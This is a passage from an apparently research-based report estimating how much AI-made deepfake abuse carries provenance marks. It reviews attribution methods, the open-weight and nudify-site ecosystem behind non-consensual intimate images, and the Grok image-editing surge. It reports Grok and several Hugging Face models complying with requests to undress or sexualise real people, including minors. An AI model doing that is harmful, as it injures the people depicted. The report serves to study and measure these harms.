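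Marking can also do harm that the formula leaves out. Nemecek and colleagues cite evidence that flagging only some misleading content increases belief in the rest. If C is low, most deepfakes will go unflagged, and some viewers may trust them more because they have seen labels on others. A mandate's net effect could then be smaller than its direct effect, and conceivably negative.

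## How investigators find out which tool made a file

The range for C narrows as investigators trace more harmful files to the tools that made them, a process called attribution. They don't need to identify the exact tool, only which of the four groups it belongs to. The group is sometimes easier to identify than the tool, since a surviving provenance mark usually points to a marking provider. It can also be harder, because a home user and a marking provider may run the same Flux model.

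### Marks left by the tool

A visible logo is the easiest evidence to read. According to *AI Watermarking*, Meta puts one on the photorealistic images it generates, and Snapchat adds a small ghost icon. But anyone can crop a logo out or paste one onto a picture from another tool, so a logo can suggest which tool made an image but can't prove it.

Signed metadata is much harder to fake. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) points out that C2PA records a file's history but doesn't prove that its content is true. This limit matters little for attribution, which depends on the history. The bigger problem is that the record is often removed before an investigator sees the file. Ali (2026), in *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection*, found no C2PA data in any of 200 AI-generated images collected from X, because the site removes it on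 upload.

Watermarks can survive such an upload, and fact-checkers now use Google's SynthID detector to look for them. Danso and Shaban (2026), in *Combatting AI with AI*, describe its use against disinformation for the fact-checking site GhanaFact. According to a guide from the EBU, an association of public broadcasters, Google offers a dashboard to early testers and to journalists who do verification work, and anyone can put an image or video into its Gemini chatbot and ask whether it has a SynthID watermark. OpenAI's checker handles images and audio but not video.

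A SynthID watermark in a file once pointed to Google. By May 2026, according to *Dream machine* (2026), the watermark was on more than 100 billion items, and Google had extended it to OpenAI, ElevenLabs and the Korean company Kakao. The watermark is still good evidence that a file came from a provider that marks its output, but investigators may not know from it which company to ask for records.

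In a rare independent test, Ali used OpenAI's checker on 200 images posted on X in the week after OpenAI launched GPT-Image-2 on 21 April 2026. The posts said the model had made the images. The checker found the SynthID watermark in 36 of the 200 images and in none of 200 older photographs. All 36 were among the 55 images posted from 25 April onwards, so OpenAI probably switched the watermark on around that date, almost a month before announcing it.

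The 65% hit rate after 25 April (36 of 55) is an imperfect measure of how well the watermark survives. Some of the 19 misses may be images that people made earlier and posted late, and others may come from a different tool, since Ali relied only on the posts to identify the generator.

Even a certain detection can mislead when someone used several tools on one file. If a person generates a portrait with a mainstream chatbot and then turns it into a sexual image with an open-weight model, the chatbot's watermark may survive in part of the picture. An investigator could then attribute the abuse to a company whose system made only the harmless part. *SynthID-Image* (2025), Google's description of its image watermark, lists such "fractional watermarks" among the problems that need more work.

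Consumer checkers are also poorly suited to NCII. A victim may not want to upload an intimate image to a company's chatbot, and if the image shows a child, uploading it may be a crime.

### Company logs and account bans

A provider's records can reveal more than a mark does, because they may connect a file to an account, a prompt and a time. In principle, a provider could store a copy or fingerprint of everything it generates and check any suspicious file against that store. Zhao, Gunn and colleagues (2024) object in *SoK*, a survey of watermarking, that this takes a lot of storage and coordination between companies, could expose private interactions, and can't be applied to open-source models. Guan, Arosemena and colleagues (2026) add in *Toward Accountable AI-Generated Content on Social Platforms* that many cloud services keep minimal logs and that investigators depend on companies in other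 jurisdictions to cooperate.

Guan and colleagues propose that the generator embed a cryptographically signed identifier in each image, linking it to the user. Investigators would decode the identifier only after a classifier had flagged the post as harmful. This goes well beyond the EU's approach, which doesn't require a mark to reveal who used the tool. Like logging, it has a gap for models that people run at home.

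Account bans are weaker evidence than logs. The number of banned accounts does not measure how many files were made or how many victims there were, and a company may ban someone for an attempt that its filters blocked. A ban helps show which tool made a file only when the company connects the banned account to a file found elsewhere.

### Guessing the generator of an image

Investigators can try to identify the generator with a forensic classifier, which uses statistical traces in the file, much as they can match a photograph to a camera by its sensor noise. In *Scalable Black-Box Model Attribution for Images*, Livne, Jevnisek and Avidan (2026) split each image into squares of 64 by 64 pixels. A small neural network scores every square against each candidate generator, and the scores are combined to pick one. On clean images, this method identified the right generator 98.9% of the time among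 25 candidates, and 95.0% of the time among 27 in a second dataset, OpenFake.

*Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election* (2025), by the researchers who built OpenFake, says that the dataset's synthetic images came from running captions through the generators. The 95.0% is therefore best read as a laboratory result, although Livne and colleagues describe the images as collected in the wild.

Ali's images from X are a harder test, though they all supposedly came from one generator. Ali ran the same 200 through a commercial classifier from Hive, which flagged 168 as synthetic and listed GPT-Image-2 as the most likely source of 117 (70% of the flagged images and 59% of the whole set). It attributed another 12 to an earlier OpenAI model, which would be close enough for estimating C. It attributed at least 11 to the Stable Diffusion, Flux or Qwen families, whose weights can be downloaded, so relying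 on Hive's attributions could have put those images in the wrong group.

Hive's detector evidently already covered GPT-Image-2, since the model was one of its possible answers. Ali also tested three open-source detectors on 2,000 images from the model, which was released after the detectors were trained. One recognised 85% of the images as synthetic but also flagged 17% of real photographs, another recognised 79% and flagged 6%, and the third recognised only 7.5%. None of the three was designed to name the source. A detector may therefore recognise an image from a new generator as synthetic even if the image can't be traced to that generator.

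In *ImageAttributionBench*, Mou, Wei and colleagues (2026) show that attribution can fail even among known generators. They tested 13 methods on images from 31 generators, 17 open-source and 14 commercial. Average accuracy was 90.4% on clean images but 47.3% after compression, blurring or shrinking. When they trained the methods on one kind of subject, such as cats or bedrooms, and tested them on others, accuracy was 45.6%, and it fell to 24.2% when the images were also degraded. Guessing would give about 3%, so the methods still detected some signal, but not enough to justify accusing a company.

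Results vary widely around the averages. One method, Omni-DFA, still reached 90.0% on degraded images but only 39.8% on unfamiliar subjects. That weakness matters for NCII because a classifier trained on landscapes and ordinary portraits would have to work on sexual imagery. *Not the Scalar, but Its Evolution* (November 2026) still treats unknown processing by social platforms as a central obstacle.

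A classifier can't name a generator that was absent from its training, so it should label that generator's files "unknown". Livne and colleagues trained their classifier on 17 of the OpenFake generators and added images from the other ten at test time, repeating this with five random splits. They measured the area under a curve that plots correct attributions of known generators against false acceptances of unknown ones. The average was 0.875, where 1 is perfect.

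The classifier did worst on fine-tunes, which are modified versions of a known model, and confidently attributed them to other models in the same family. This matters here because people who want sexual images can fine-tune an open-weight model to make them. A careless count could then attribute those files to the company that published the original model.

Adding the ten missing generators took about two minutes of further training and raised accuracy on them to 85.1%, while accuracy on the original 17 fell from 95.8% to 93.3%. But this requires labelled images from each new generator, which may be difficult to get from a private abuse tool. Thieu, Zhang and Bai (2026), in *Unknown Aware AI-Generated Content Attribution*, use unlabelled images from the internet instead. They train a classifier to recognise one target generator, OpenAI's DALL·E 3, and treat every internet image as not from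 DALL·E 3. This improved the classifier's performance against unseen generators. If many of the internet images were from DALL·E 3, however, the training would make the classifier more likely to miss that generator's images. Thieu and colleagues limit that risk by requiring the classifier to keep performing well on labelled examples.

### Guessing the source of a cloned voice

Laboratory results for speech are at least as good as those for images. Neamtu, Mihalache and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring the Unknown*, used recordings from 140 text-to-speech systems in 51 languages. After they merged versions of the same system, their method correctly identified which of 110 known systems had made a clip 99.76% of the time. At a threshold meant to flag 95% of clips from unseen systems as unknown, it wrongly flagged about 2% of clips from known systems. They left robustness to real-world recordings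 for future work.

The evidence from the internet is much less encouraging. In *Towards Generalized Source Tracing for Codec-Based Deepfake Speech*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on human recordings that had gone through neural codecs, which turn speech into a compact code and rebuild the sound from it. They then tested the classifiers on speech from generators built around such codecs. *Mitigating Proxy-to-Wild Domain Gap in Deepfake Speech* (2026) reports that the test material consisted of 931 fake clips, averaging 5.5 seconds, from the official demo pages of 17 systems, none of them seen in training.

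Chen and colleagues found that classifiers trained only on the codec recordings performed poorly and tended to rely too heavily on the stretches without speech. They consider it an open challenge to make classifiers trained this way work well on speech from actual generators. The task was also easier than naming a tool, because the classifiers only had to identify traits of the codec, which several tools may share. Demo clips are probably also cleaner than a scam call recorded over a phone line.

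*Towards Zero-Shot Attribution of Synthetic Speech via Audio-Text Contrastive Retrieval* (2026) tests a method for identifying speech systems that were absent from the model's training data. The model ranks written descriptions of how systems work by how well they fit a clip, so adding a system takes only a new description. The mean reciprocal rank for the unseen systems was 58.4%, on a scale where the score is 100% if the right system always comes first and 50% if it always comes second. Such a ranking can give investigators a lead, but it isn't enough evidence for a legal case on its own.

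Investigators sometimes work out which tool made a real recording. Researchers judged that the fake Biden robocall of 2024 had probably come from ElevenLabs' tools, according to a Wired report cited by *LJ-Spoof* (2026). One success with a famous clip is weak evidence of the success rate for ordinary fraud, where often nobody has recorded the call.

### Devices, court records, forums and surveys

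A seized computer can be the best evidence that a suspect used an open-weight model. The disk may still hold the model, the software used to run it and sometimes the prompts, along with the images. If the suspect used a website instead, the disk may hold little more than browsing history or a receipt, and police then need the operator's records.

Court records can make public which tool made a file. But a prosecutor usually has to prove what the defendant made or shared, and the name of the software may not matter to the charge. If a judgment mentions only "an AI app", the tool can't be identified from it. Cases also take time to reach court, so a conviction this year may involve a tool that most offenders no longer use.

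Forum posts are a quicker source and show which tools people recommend, complain about or need help with, but investigators can rarely trace a post to a particular file, and some boasts are false. Surveys of offenders could uncover cases that no victim reported, but offenders have reason to lie and may not know what they used. For example, someone who paid an undressing site may have no idea which model it ran.

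### Which way the evidence leans

Each method finds some tools more easily than others, and the resulting bias can be large. Let t₁ be the fraction of files from marking providers that investigators manage to trace, and t₂ the fraction for all other tools. Then, among traced files,

odds of a marking provider = true odds × (t₁ ÷ t₂)

Suppose providers that mark their output made 300 of 1,000 harmful files, and investigators trace 60% of those but only 20% of the rest. They would trace 180 files to marking providers and 140 to other tools, so marking providers would appear to account for 56% of harmful files instead of 30%.

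The bias can also create a false trend. Anyone who traced Ali's images with SynthID alone would have seen OpenAI's share jump from zero to 65% on 25 April, although every image supposedly came from the same OpenAI model. Similar jumps are likely as more providers add watermarks.

Investigators can correct for missed marks if someone measures the detection rate separately. Suppose a detector with no false positives finds a watermark in 13% of a random sample of harmful images. If it catches 65% of watermarked images after upload, the share that originally had a watermark is 13 ÷ 65, or 20%. If the 65% came from a test of only 55 images, sampling error in that test alone would widen the estimate to a range of about 17% to 25%. The estimate would still be too low if offenders remove marks more often than the people in the test did.

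Company reports also overrepresent providers that mark their files, at least when large companies publish the most about abuse. OpenAI can report misuse of its own services, but no company sees what people generate on their home computers. A firm that looks harder for abuse will also report more of it, so a company may appear to have less abuse only because it looked less.

Forum evidence, by contrast, likely understates the share of simple commercial services, including those that mark their output. People who post technical advice are more skilled than the average offender, and they have more reason to discuss open-weight models than a one-tap app. Evidence from seized devices probably has a similar bias, since local software leaves more traces on a disk than a website does.

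Incident databases follow press coverage, which favours famous victims, viral clips and elections. *Fit for Purpose?* (2025) draws on the Political Deepfakes Incident Database, whose cases come mainly from the United States and circulated on social media. The database also includes authentic material that someone falsely called a deepfake. Such databases will seldom include a fake nude that circulates in one school or a cloned voice on a private call. Reporters may also find it easier to name a famous chatbot than an obscure app, which would raise the apparent share of providers that mark their output, but nobody seems to have measured this.

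These biases don't cancel out predictably. A finding deserves more confidence when sources with opposite biases support it, for instance if company reports and seized devices both pointed to open-weight models.

### The missing dataset

A brief search found no dataset from 2025 or 2026 that records which tools made a large set of harmful or fact-checked items. It therefore found no breakdown by tool across the three harms and no published figure for the share of items whose tool is unknown.

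The closest available sources don't identify the tool that made each file. ImageWhisperer's *Yearly Fact Check Intelligence Report* covers nearly 3,900 fact-checked claims from January to May 2026, including 422 AI-generated images, 322 AI-generated videos and 136 deepfake videos. It breaks these down by month, severity and type of claim. *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election* examined images from X, Bluesky and Reddit in the week around the vote, but its detector only classified them as real or synthetic.

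Research datasets such as OpenFake and ImageAttributionBench record which generator made each image, because the researchers made the images themselves. But the share of images from each generator reflects the researchers' choices, not what offenders use. Fact-checkers could begin to collect that information by recording which detectors they tried on each synthetic item and what each one found, with "unknown" allowed as an answer. For now, estimates of C have to come from separate evidence on each harm.

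## Sexual images made with open-weight models and purpose-built services

Much of the evidence on NCII concerns open-weight models and purpose-built abuse tools, two of the four groups of tools. The more NCII comes from these two groups, the lower C is.

### From a base model to a paying customer

*How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) draws on more than a hundred sources to map the technologies behind NCII, from training data to payment processors. One common chain starts with an open-weight image generator, or base model, such as Stable Diffusion or Flux. Base models are trained on huge collections of captioned web pictures, and researchers have found pornography in several such collections. A base model can therefore often generate a naked body, but it can't on its own reproduce the likeness of a particular private person.

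Some users supply that knowledge with a LoRA (short for low-rank adaptation), a small add-on that captures one person's likeness. If one layer of the model is a grid of 4,000 by 4,000 numbers, retraining the whole layer would change 16 million numbers. A LoRA leaves the grid unchanged and adds a correction to it, which is the product of two thin grids, for example 4,000 by 16 and 16 by 4,000. These hold 128,000 numbers, less than 1% of the original, so the add-on takes little computing power to make and is easy to share. The technique has many harmless uses, such as imitating a drawing style. Newer models can also edit a photograph directly or turn it into a short video, so one picture of the victim is enough, without an add-on.

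Some operators run a model on a server and sell the results to people with no technical skill, who upload a photograph to a website or send it to a bot in a messaging app. *My body is not your Porn* (2026) describes a South Korean Telegram room with more than 220,000 participants, where a bot could return a sexual deepfake five to seven seconds after receiving a woman's photograph.

Freelancers sell a slower version of the same service. *From Underground to Mainstream Marketplaces* identified 593 offers of AI-made sexual content on Fiverr, a mainstream freelance site, including offers to train custom sexually explicit add-ons. Just over half the sellers aimed their offers at OnlyFans, so some of their customers may want invented characters or pictures of themselves.

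### Counting the add-ons

*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) gives the most detailed count of add-ons. It counts as a deepfake model every model on Civitai, a site for sharing image models, that its uploader had tagged "Celebrity", because an initial check suggested that these models were almost always meant to produce photorealistic pictures of identifiable people. By December 2024 there were 34,439 of them, with 14,908,183 downloads, and 80% carried the LoRA tag.

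The often-repeated figure that 96% of deepfake models depict women comes from a smaller dataset. Hawkins and colleagues hand-labelled 15,349 variants of Stable Diffusion and Flux from Civitai and Hugging Face. They judged about 2,080 of these to be deepfake models, of which 96% depicted women, going by the names. In the larger Civitai list, 97 of the 100 most downloaded models depicted a woman, one a man and two a mixed group.

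Download counts are a poor measure of how many images people make. One person may download an add-on and never use it, another may make thousands of pictures with it, and a website operator may download it once and serve many customers. The 100 most popular models, 0.3% of the list, accounted for nearly 10% of the downloads.

The number of add-ons can also overstate the number of victims, because popular targets have several each. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) found links on the forum 4chan to 864 sexually explicit add-ons for specific people. Almost all depicted female celebrities, of whom there were only 492. Hawkins and colleagues' count probably also misses some victims, because they could not include add-ons that people trained privately and never published.

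It is also unclear how many of the 34,439 models people used for sexual images. Uploaders tagged 14.5% of them "sexy" but well under 1% "nude" or "nsfw". Civitai's rules forbade sexual depictions of real people, so uploaders had a reason to avoid explicit tags. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026) found 321 paid requests on the site for deepfakes of real people, 289 of them women, but only 24 of the requests were openly sexual. The rest may have been innocent, or customers may have deliberately avoided explicit wording.

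### Skilled users and novices on two forums

Forum posts give a better idea of how people use these resources. For *Characterizing Resource Sharing Practices on Underground Internet Forum Synthetic Non-Consensual Intimate Image*, Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) collected 282,154 comments from a recurring 4chan thread devoted to NCII and 78,308 posts and comments from six Reddit communities for sexual AI content. Both sets cover 9 June to 21 November 2025. The researchers viewed only the text, not the images.

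On 4chan, they used keywords to find mentions of tools and other resources:

| Resource | Comments that mentioned it |
|---|---|
| LoRA add-ons | 13,834 |
| Models | 10,009 |
| Prompts | 6,209 |
| Graphical interfaces for running models | 4,088 |
| File-sharing services | 4,014 |
| Commercial undressing products | 284 |

Add-ons came up almost 50 times as often as commercial products, and three quarters of the requests for resources were for something to help a person generate images independently. Experienced users who taught newcomers tended to dislike the commercial tools. These findings fit the earlier expectation that forums overrepresent technically skilled offenders.

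But not all the models they mentioned were open-weight. Grok, the chatbot whose output consistently carried marks in file tests, accounted for 12.9% of model mentions, slightly more than Stable Diffusion's 11.7%. The comparison is rough because some comments name only a specialised model, not the base model it was built on. One specialised undressing model had 1,049 mentions, nearly as many as Stable Diffusion.

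On Reddit, Medeiros and colleagues searched for the names of 54 commercial undressing apps and found them in 3,683 posts and comments, or 4.7%. Two thirds of these contained a referral link, which typically earns the poster credits on the app. Because the search covered only commercial products, it can't show what share of Reddit users prefer them to local models. However, the undressing model with 1,049 mentions on 4chan had only 18 on Reddit, which supports the contrast between the forums.

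Some novices learn to make images themselves. Of 172 named 4chan users who posted generated content, 71 had taken part in another role first, and 40 of those had exchanged posts with someone who taught techniques. Medeiros and colleagues conclude that teachers help produce new offenders. That is plausible, but more than 95% of comments were anonymous, and the figures don't show how many people talked to a teacher and never made anything.

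They also suggest that Civitai's removal of models depicting real people, in May 2025, may have pushed the exchange of such models onto 4chan, where mentions of resources rose briefly in July and August. This is weak evidence because their data start in June, leaving no level from before the removal for comparison. The removal does seem to have left models available elsewhere. Nearly all the sexually explicit models that Cui and colleagues found through 4chan in early 2026 were on a single archive site, where 63% of the models had been deleted from their original platform at least once but could still be downloaded.

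### Which models made the images on 4chan

Cui and colleagues tried to identify the generators from the files themselves. They collected the archived threads from 27 January to 8 March 2026 on a 4chan board where people ask others to make sexual images. They used software to remove pictures without nudity, then used Hive's commercial classifier to find fully synthetic images and a detector they had trained to find real photographs in which AI had replaced only the clothes. This gave 15,902 images. They also included all 8,203 videos, because more than 98% of a sample of 200 were AI-generated sexual content.

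They attributed each fully synthetic image to the model that Hive ranked first, and each video to the model that won a majority vote over five frames. The Stable Diffusion family accounted for 42.4% of the images (the abstract gives 42.7%) and Flux for 15.3%. Among videos, Wan accounted for 66.5% and Hunyuan for 7.3%. The weights of all four model families can be downloaded. The 2,363 partly edited photographs were not attributed to any model, because Hive often classifies such pictures as real.

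The four families account for about 13,900 of the board's 24,105 files, or 57.5%. If none of those came from a marking provider, C by file is at most about 42.5% for this board. It is probably well below that, since many of the remaining files may come from other open-weight models. It could be as low as zero, because no particular share can be traced to marking providers from the published percentages.

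Even the upper bound could be too low, for two reasons. Hive sometimes attributes a commercial model's images to an open-weight family, as it did with some of Ali's. Some of the files may also have come from a hosted service such as Black Forest Labs' API, which marks its output. Recent versions of Wan are also available through paid hosting. Testing the same files for surviving watermarks would help with both problems.

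The bound also depends on a few prolific users. Sixty-one named users posted a fifth of all the files, and one of them posted 780, so one person's choice of software could change a model's share by about three percentage points.

Likeness add-ons matter less than their popularity suggests when counted by victim. SDXL, a version of Stable Diffusion with many celebrity add-ons, accounted for 36.4% of the celebrity images but 18.2% of the images of other people. Private individuals were the targets in 55.8% of all files and 74.8% of requests. Few of them will have a published add-on, and tools that work from one photograph can depict them without it.

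Cui and colleagues see a large shift towards private victims, who made up only 4.7% of targets in earlier studies. Part of the difference comes from where researchers looked. Han, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing the MrDeepFakes Sexual Deepfake Marketplace*, studied what was then the most prominent market for sexual deepfakes. According to Cui and colleagues, that site restricted its content to celebrities and charged for custom work, and the face-swapping programs common at the time took considerable skill to use. The restriction didn't always hold, since WUSF (2025) noted several cases involving people who weren't public figures. Still, a site that bars private targets will show few of them, however many exist elsewhere. The market closed in May 2025 after losing a critical service provider and data, so it can't provide a newer figure.

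Most requests for images on 4chan went unanswered. Cui and colleagues compared faces in requests with faces in later posts and found a response to 22.6% of requests. Medeiros and colleagues found replies with content to only 0.4% of generation requests in their thread, but their method relied on text and reply links, so it would miss a picture posted without a link to the request. Some of the people who didn't get an image may turn to a service that sells one.

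### Free image editors on Hugging Face

People without a powerful computer can also use open-weight models for free. Hugging Face lets developers host a model on a web page, called a Space, where anyone can try it. *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026), a report for the research organisation AI Forensics, examined these pages in three ways.

The researchers first had a language model review the code of the most-liked Spaces, up to 100 for each of 14 generative tasks. Only 3% of the Spaces had any check on the finished image or video, and none screened the user's prompt or uploaded picture. A model can still refuse a request without these checks, so the researchers next tested nine models that powered prominent image-editing Spaces. Seven of the nine complied when given an AI-generated picture of a person and one plain request to undress that person, with no attempt to evade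 safeguards.

Finally, they published their own image-editing Spaces, which recorded each request and returned an error message instead of a picture. The pages did not advertise any sexual use. In a week they received 1,081 distinct requests in 33 languages. An AI classifier labelled 73% of the requests as sexual, and the researchers checked a subset of its labels by hand. Of the sexual requests, 83% sought to undress or otherwise sexualise the person in the uploaded picture. These made up about 655 requests, or six in ten of all those received, and 95% of the people targeted were women.

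Bouchaud and Semenzin regard 73% as a lower bound for such Spaces, because theirs looked innocuous. But the error messages may have inflated the figure, since someone who asks for a nude image and gets an error may reword the request and try again, and each new wording would count separately. The researchers kept no account data, to protect users' privacy, so they do not know how many people made the requests. They also could not tell how many of the pictures showed real people.

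A provenance mandate is easier to apply to a Hugging Face Space than to a model run at home, because Article 50 covers complete open-source systems and a Space has an identifiable account and host. Few tools on Hugging Face marked their output in 2025, so if the developers of general-purpose Spaces complied, the files made there would begin to count towards C. But many of these developers are probably hobbyists, and authorities may not pursue them.

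### Undressing sites

Purpose-built services have a much larger audience than the forums. *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026), from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which researches online harms, identified 181 websites where people could upload a photograph of a real person and receive a sexualised image or video. Together, the sites averaged 40.1 million unique visitors a month from December 2025 to March 2026, and the largest had more than 9 million. Most services offered a few free images and then charged, typically 10 to 50 cents per generation.

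Visitor counts, like download counts, are a poor measure of how many images are made. Some visitors make no images, and a person who visits three sites may be counted three times. But if 1% of the monthly visitors made one image each, they would make about 400,000 images a month, more than 20 times the rate at which files appeared on the 4chan board. Most NCII may therefore come from services whose output the forum studies hardly cover.

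ISD's list also includes services from more than one of the four groups. Among them are face-swapping tools, clothes changers and image editors that ISD thought could be misused because they lacked safeguards. Some of these may be ordinary businesses that would start marking their output if they faced a fine. Without a breakdown of the traffic, it isn't possible to say how much that would raise C.

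For *Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem* (2025), Gibson, Olszewski and colleagues examined 20 undressing sites in July 2024, going through the pages as a new user would and recording what each site advertised. Eighteen offered automated undressing, and nine offered to place the person in a sexual act. Nineteen specialised in images of women, and only half of the 20 sites mentioned that the person in the picture must consent. For ethical reasons, the researchers uploaded no pictures, so they could not confirm that the tools worked as advertised.

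Five of the 20 sites sold API access to their highest-paying customers, which would let another website resell the same system under its own name. ISD also found that clusters of sites shared hosting and branding. The 181 sites may therefore depend on far fewer systems, and testing one system could show whether images from several sites carry provenance marks.

Kaylee Williams of Columbia University found that only 12 of 29 "undressing" apps could make sexual images of men, according to *New Study Examines Features and Policies for 29 AI 'Undressing' Apps* (Bernard, 2025). When given a picture of a man, the other apps added female sexual characteristics. This suggests that the operators had trained or adapted their models mainly on images of women, but it doesn't identify the base model.

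### Young people and child abuse imagery

There is less evidence on which tools young offenders use. Hawkins and colleagues cite surveys in which 15% of US high school students had heard of a sexual deepfake of someone associated with their school, and 13% of British teenagers had experienced a sexual deepfake. Both figures measure exposure, so they don't show which tools were used. A teenager with a phone would find a hosted service much easier than running a model at home, but ease of use alone doesn't show how common each is.

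Surveys of offenders might not show which tools were used, because some offenders pay another person to make the image. *My body is not your Porn* describes a widely reported South Korean case from 2021 in which a middle school student went online to commission a sexual deepfake of two 15-year-old girls.

Direct evidence shows that people try to use open-weight models to make child abuse imagery. In the Hugging Face experiment, 6.7% of the sexual requests, or about 53, targeted a minor. Civitai reported that it had blocked 400 attempts to upload models optimised for such imagery and was removing roughly five to ten models a month. Hawkins and colleagues found no model on Civitai designed for photorealistic depictions of minors, so the site's screening may have worked reasonably well.

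Medeiros and colleagues flagged 4,153 of the 4chan comments (1.5%) for text that referred to minors. Most of these concerned adult public figures in underage scenarios, or public figures close to the age of majority, so the figure isn't a count of images of children. People have also used mainstream chatbots, including Grok, to sexualise pictures of children. Only bodies that may lawfully examine the files, such as police forces and the UK's Internet Watch Foundation, could provide a breakdown by tool.

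### Do these services all run on open-weight models?

Writers on NCII often state that undressing services are built on open-weight models. ISD says they are "typically" built on general-purpose models such as Stable Diffusion or Flux, but does not say how many sites anyone checked. *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* (2025) describes more than 200 dedicated undressing tools as building on open-source models, citing earlier publications. The 200 figure is a count of tools, not of tools whose model someone has identified.

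Possibly no commercial undressing site has had its base model independently verified, and the more direct evidence comes from elsewhere. Bouchaud and Semenzin could identify the nine models they tested because Hugging Face shows what its Spaces run, but those Spaces were free demos. Cui and colleagues estimated which models made files on 4chan but did not learn which service, if any, had produced them. Gibson and colleagues uploaded nothing, so they had no output to analyse.

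The claim is still plausible, because an operator who downloads a model pays no licence fee to a company that could cut off access, and can remove any filter that comes with the model. But not every service necessarily works this way. Ding and colleagues report that people have used closed models from xAI, Google and OpenAI to make NCII, through chatbots or APIs. A website could in principle pass its customers' photographs to such a model and sell the results as its own.

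An undressing site's output is unlikely to carry marks whether the site runs Stable Diffusion or a model its operator built from scratch, so that difference doesn't affect the coverage share. The share does depend on whether any of the popular sites secretly resell the output of a marking provider. Researchers could test for resale without using a real person's picture by submitting an AI-generated image of a fictional adult, as Bouchaud and Semenzin did, and checking the result for signed metadata and known watermarks. The source image would have to be unmarked, and a negative result would be hard to interpret, since the site might have removed any marks before delivering the file.

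## Sexual images made with mainstream chatbots and app-store apps

One of the largest known bursts of AI-made sexual images came from a mainstream chatbot. Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, has its own account on X, the social network xAI owns. In December 2025 xAI enabled the account to edit pictures. Anyone could then reply to a woman's photograph on X with a one-line request to put her in a bikini, and Grok would post the altered picture in the same thread.

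Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, point out that an abuser previously had to find a capable tool, upload a photograph of the victim, generate the image in private and then publish it somewhere else. On X, a single public reply replaced all these steps, and the victim's photograph was often already on the site.

### The surge and the restrictions

Interest rose sharply on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation by Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), reports that Grok's account had posted 311,762 images in the previous nine days. From 31 December to 8 January, the account posted more than 4.4 million images, or about 490,000 a day, a 14-fold increase.

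*Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) reported that by 3 January Grok's account had admitted "lapses in safeguards" and promised urgent fixes. A few days later, the deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh analysed 24 hours of the account's posts and found that it was still posting images that were sexually suggestive or undressed people, at a rate of about 6,700 an hour, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026).

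On 8 January (9 January in some accounts), X limited Grok's image tools on its site to paying subscribers. Conger and colleagues write that this significantly reduced the number of images, but they give no figure. On 14 January, X announced that no users, including paying subscribers, would be able to prompt Grok's account for pictures of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then largely ignored requests for bikinis but still produced pictures of women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Neither restriction covered Grok's separate app and website, where users could still make sexual images in private.

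### What the two estimates counted

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in the 11 days from 29 December, including about 23,000 that probably showed children. It extrapolated from a random sample of 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images Grok produced in that period. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that 12,995 of the sampled images, or 65%, were sexualised, and that 101 of those probably showed children.

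Sampling error makes the total uncertain by only about 30,000 either way. The estimate for images of children is proportionally less certain because it is based on 101 cases, and it could plausibly be anywhere from 19,000 to 28,000. The definition of a sexualized image matters more than sampling error. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* explains that CCDH counted photorealistic pictures of people in sexual positions or situations, pictures showing sexual fluids, and pictures of people in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing, which would include Musk's bikini picture of himself. CCDH also didn't look at the prompts, so its count doesn't separate altered photographs of real people from pictures of people who don't exist.

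Conger and colleagues used a different method and reached a lower estimate. They used one AI model to identify women in 525,000 images from 1 to 7 January and another to classify images as sexual, then checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41% of the images were sexualised images of women, which for 4.4 million images means at least 1.8 million. Their estimate is lower partly because CCDH also counted men and children.

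Neither estimate established whether the people pictured had consented, so neither is a count of NCII. Later accounts often overlook this. OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026) describes all 3 million as non-consensual. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) refers to at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse material, but that number is a central estimate rather than a minimum, and CCDH's definition included swimwear. The EU's new prohibition covers intimate parts and sexually explicit activity, so many of the bikini pictures would probably fall outside it.

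Even if only a tenth of the 1.8 million images were non-consensual, Grok would have produced 180,000 such images in nine days. By comparison, the 4chan board that Cui and colleagues studied received 24,105 files in about six weeks, and MrDeepFakes hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023, according to Conger and colleagues.

### Grok after the restrictions

Fontana and colleagues studied what Grok's account was still producing a month after the second restriction. Between 19 February and 27 March 2026, they collected about 2 million public conversations with Grok, sampled at random times of day. They were able to analyse 50,041 in which Grok had generated an image. An open-weight model flagged 2,643 in which a user had apparently asked for a sexualised image of a real person and Grok had complied. A human annotator reviewed all 2,643 and confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of the conversations analysed.

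In 57 of the confirmed cases, the users wrote as though they were the person in the picture. Without those cases, the rate is 2.94%. In the remaining cases, the person in the picture may still have consented, but this count is much closer to a count of NCII than the January estimates are.

| | Conger and colleagues | CCDH | Fontana and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | 525,000 images | 20,000 images | 50,041 conversations with a Grok image |
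| Sample dates | 1–7 January | 11 days from 29 December | 19 February–27 March |
| What counted | Sexualised images of women | Sexualised images of anyone, including in swimwear | A request to sexualise a real person, which Grok met |
| Considered the prompt | No | No | Yes |
| Share | At least 41% | 65% | About 3% |

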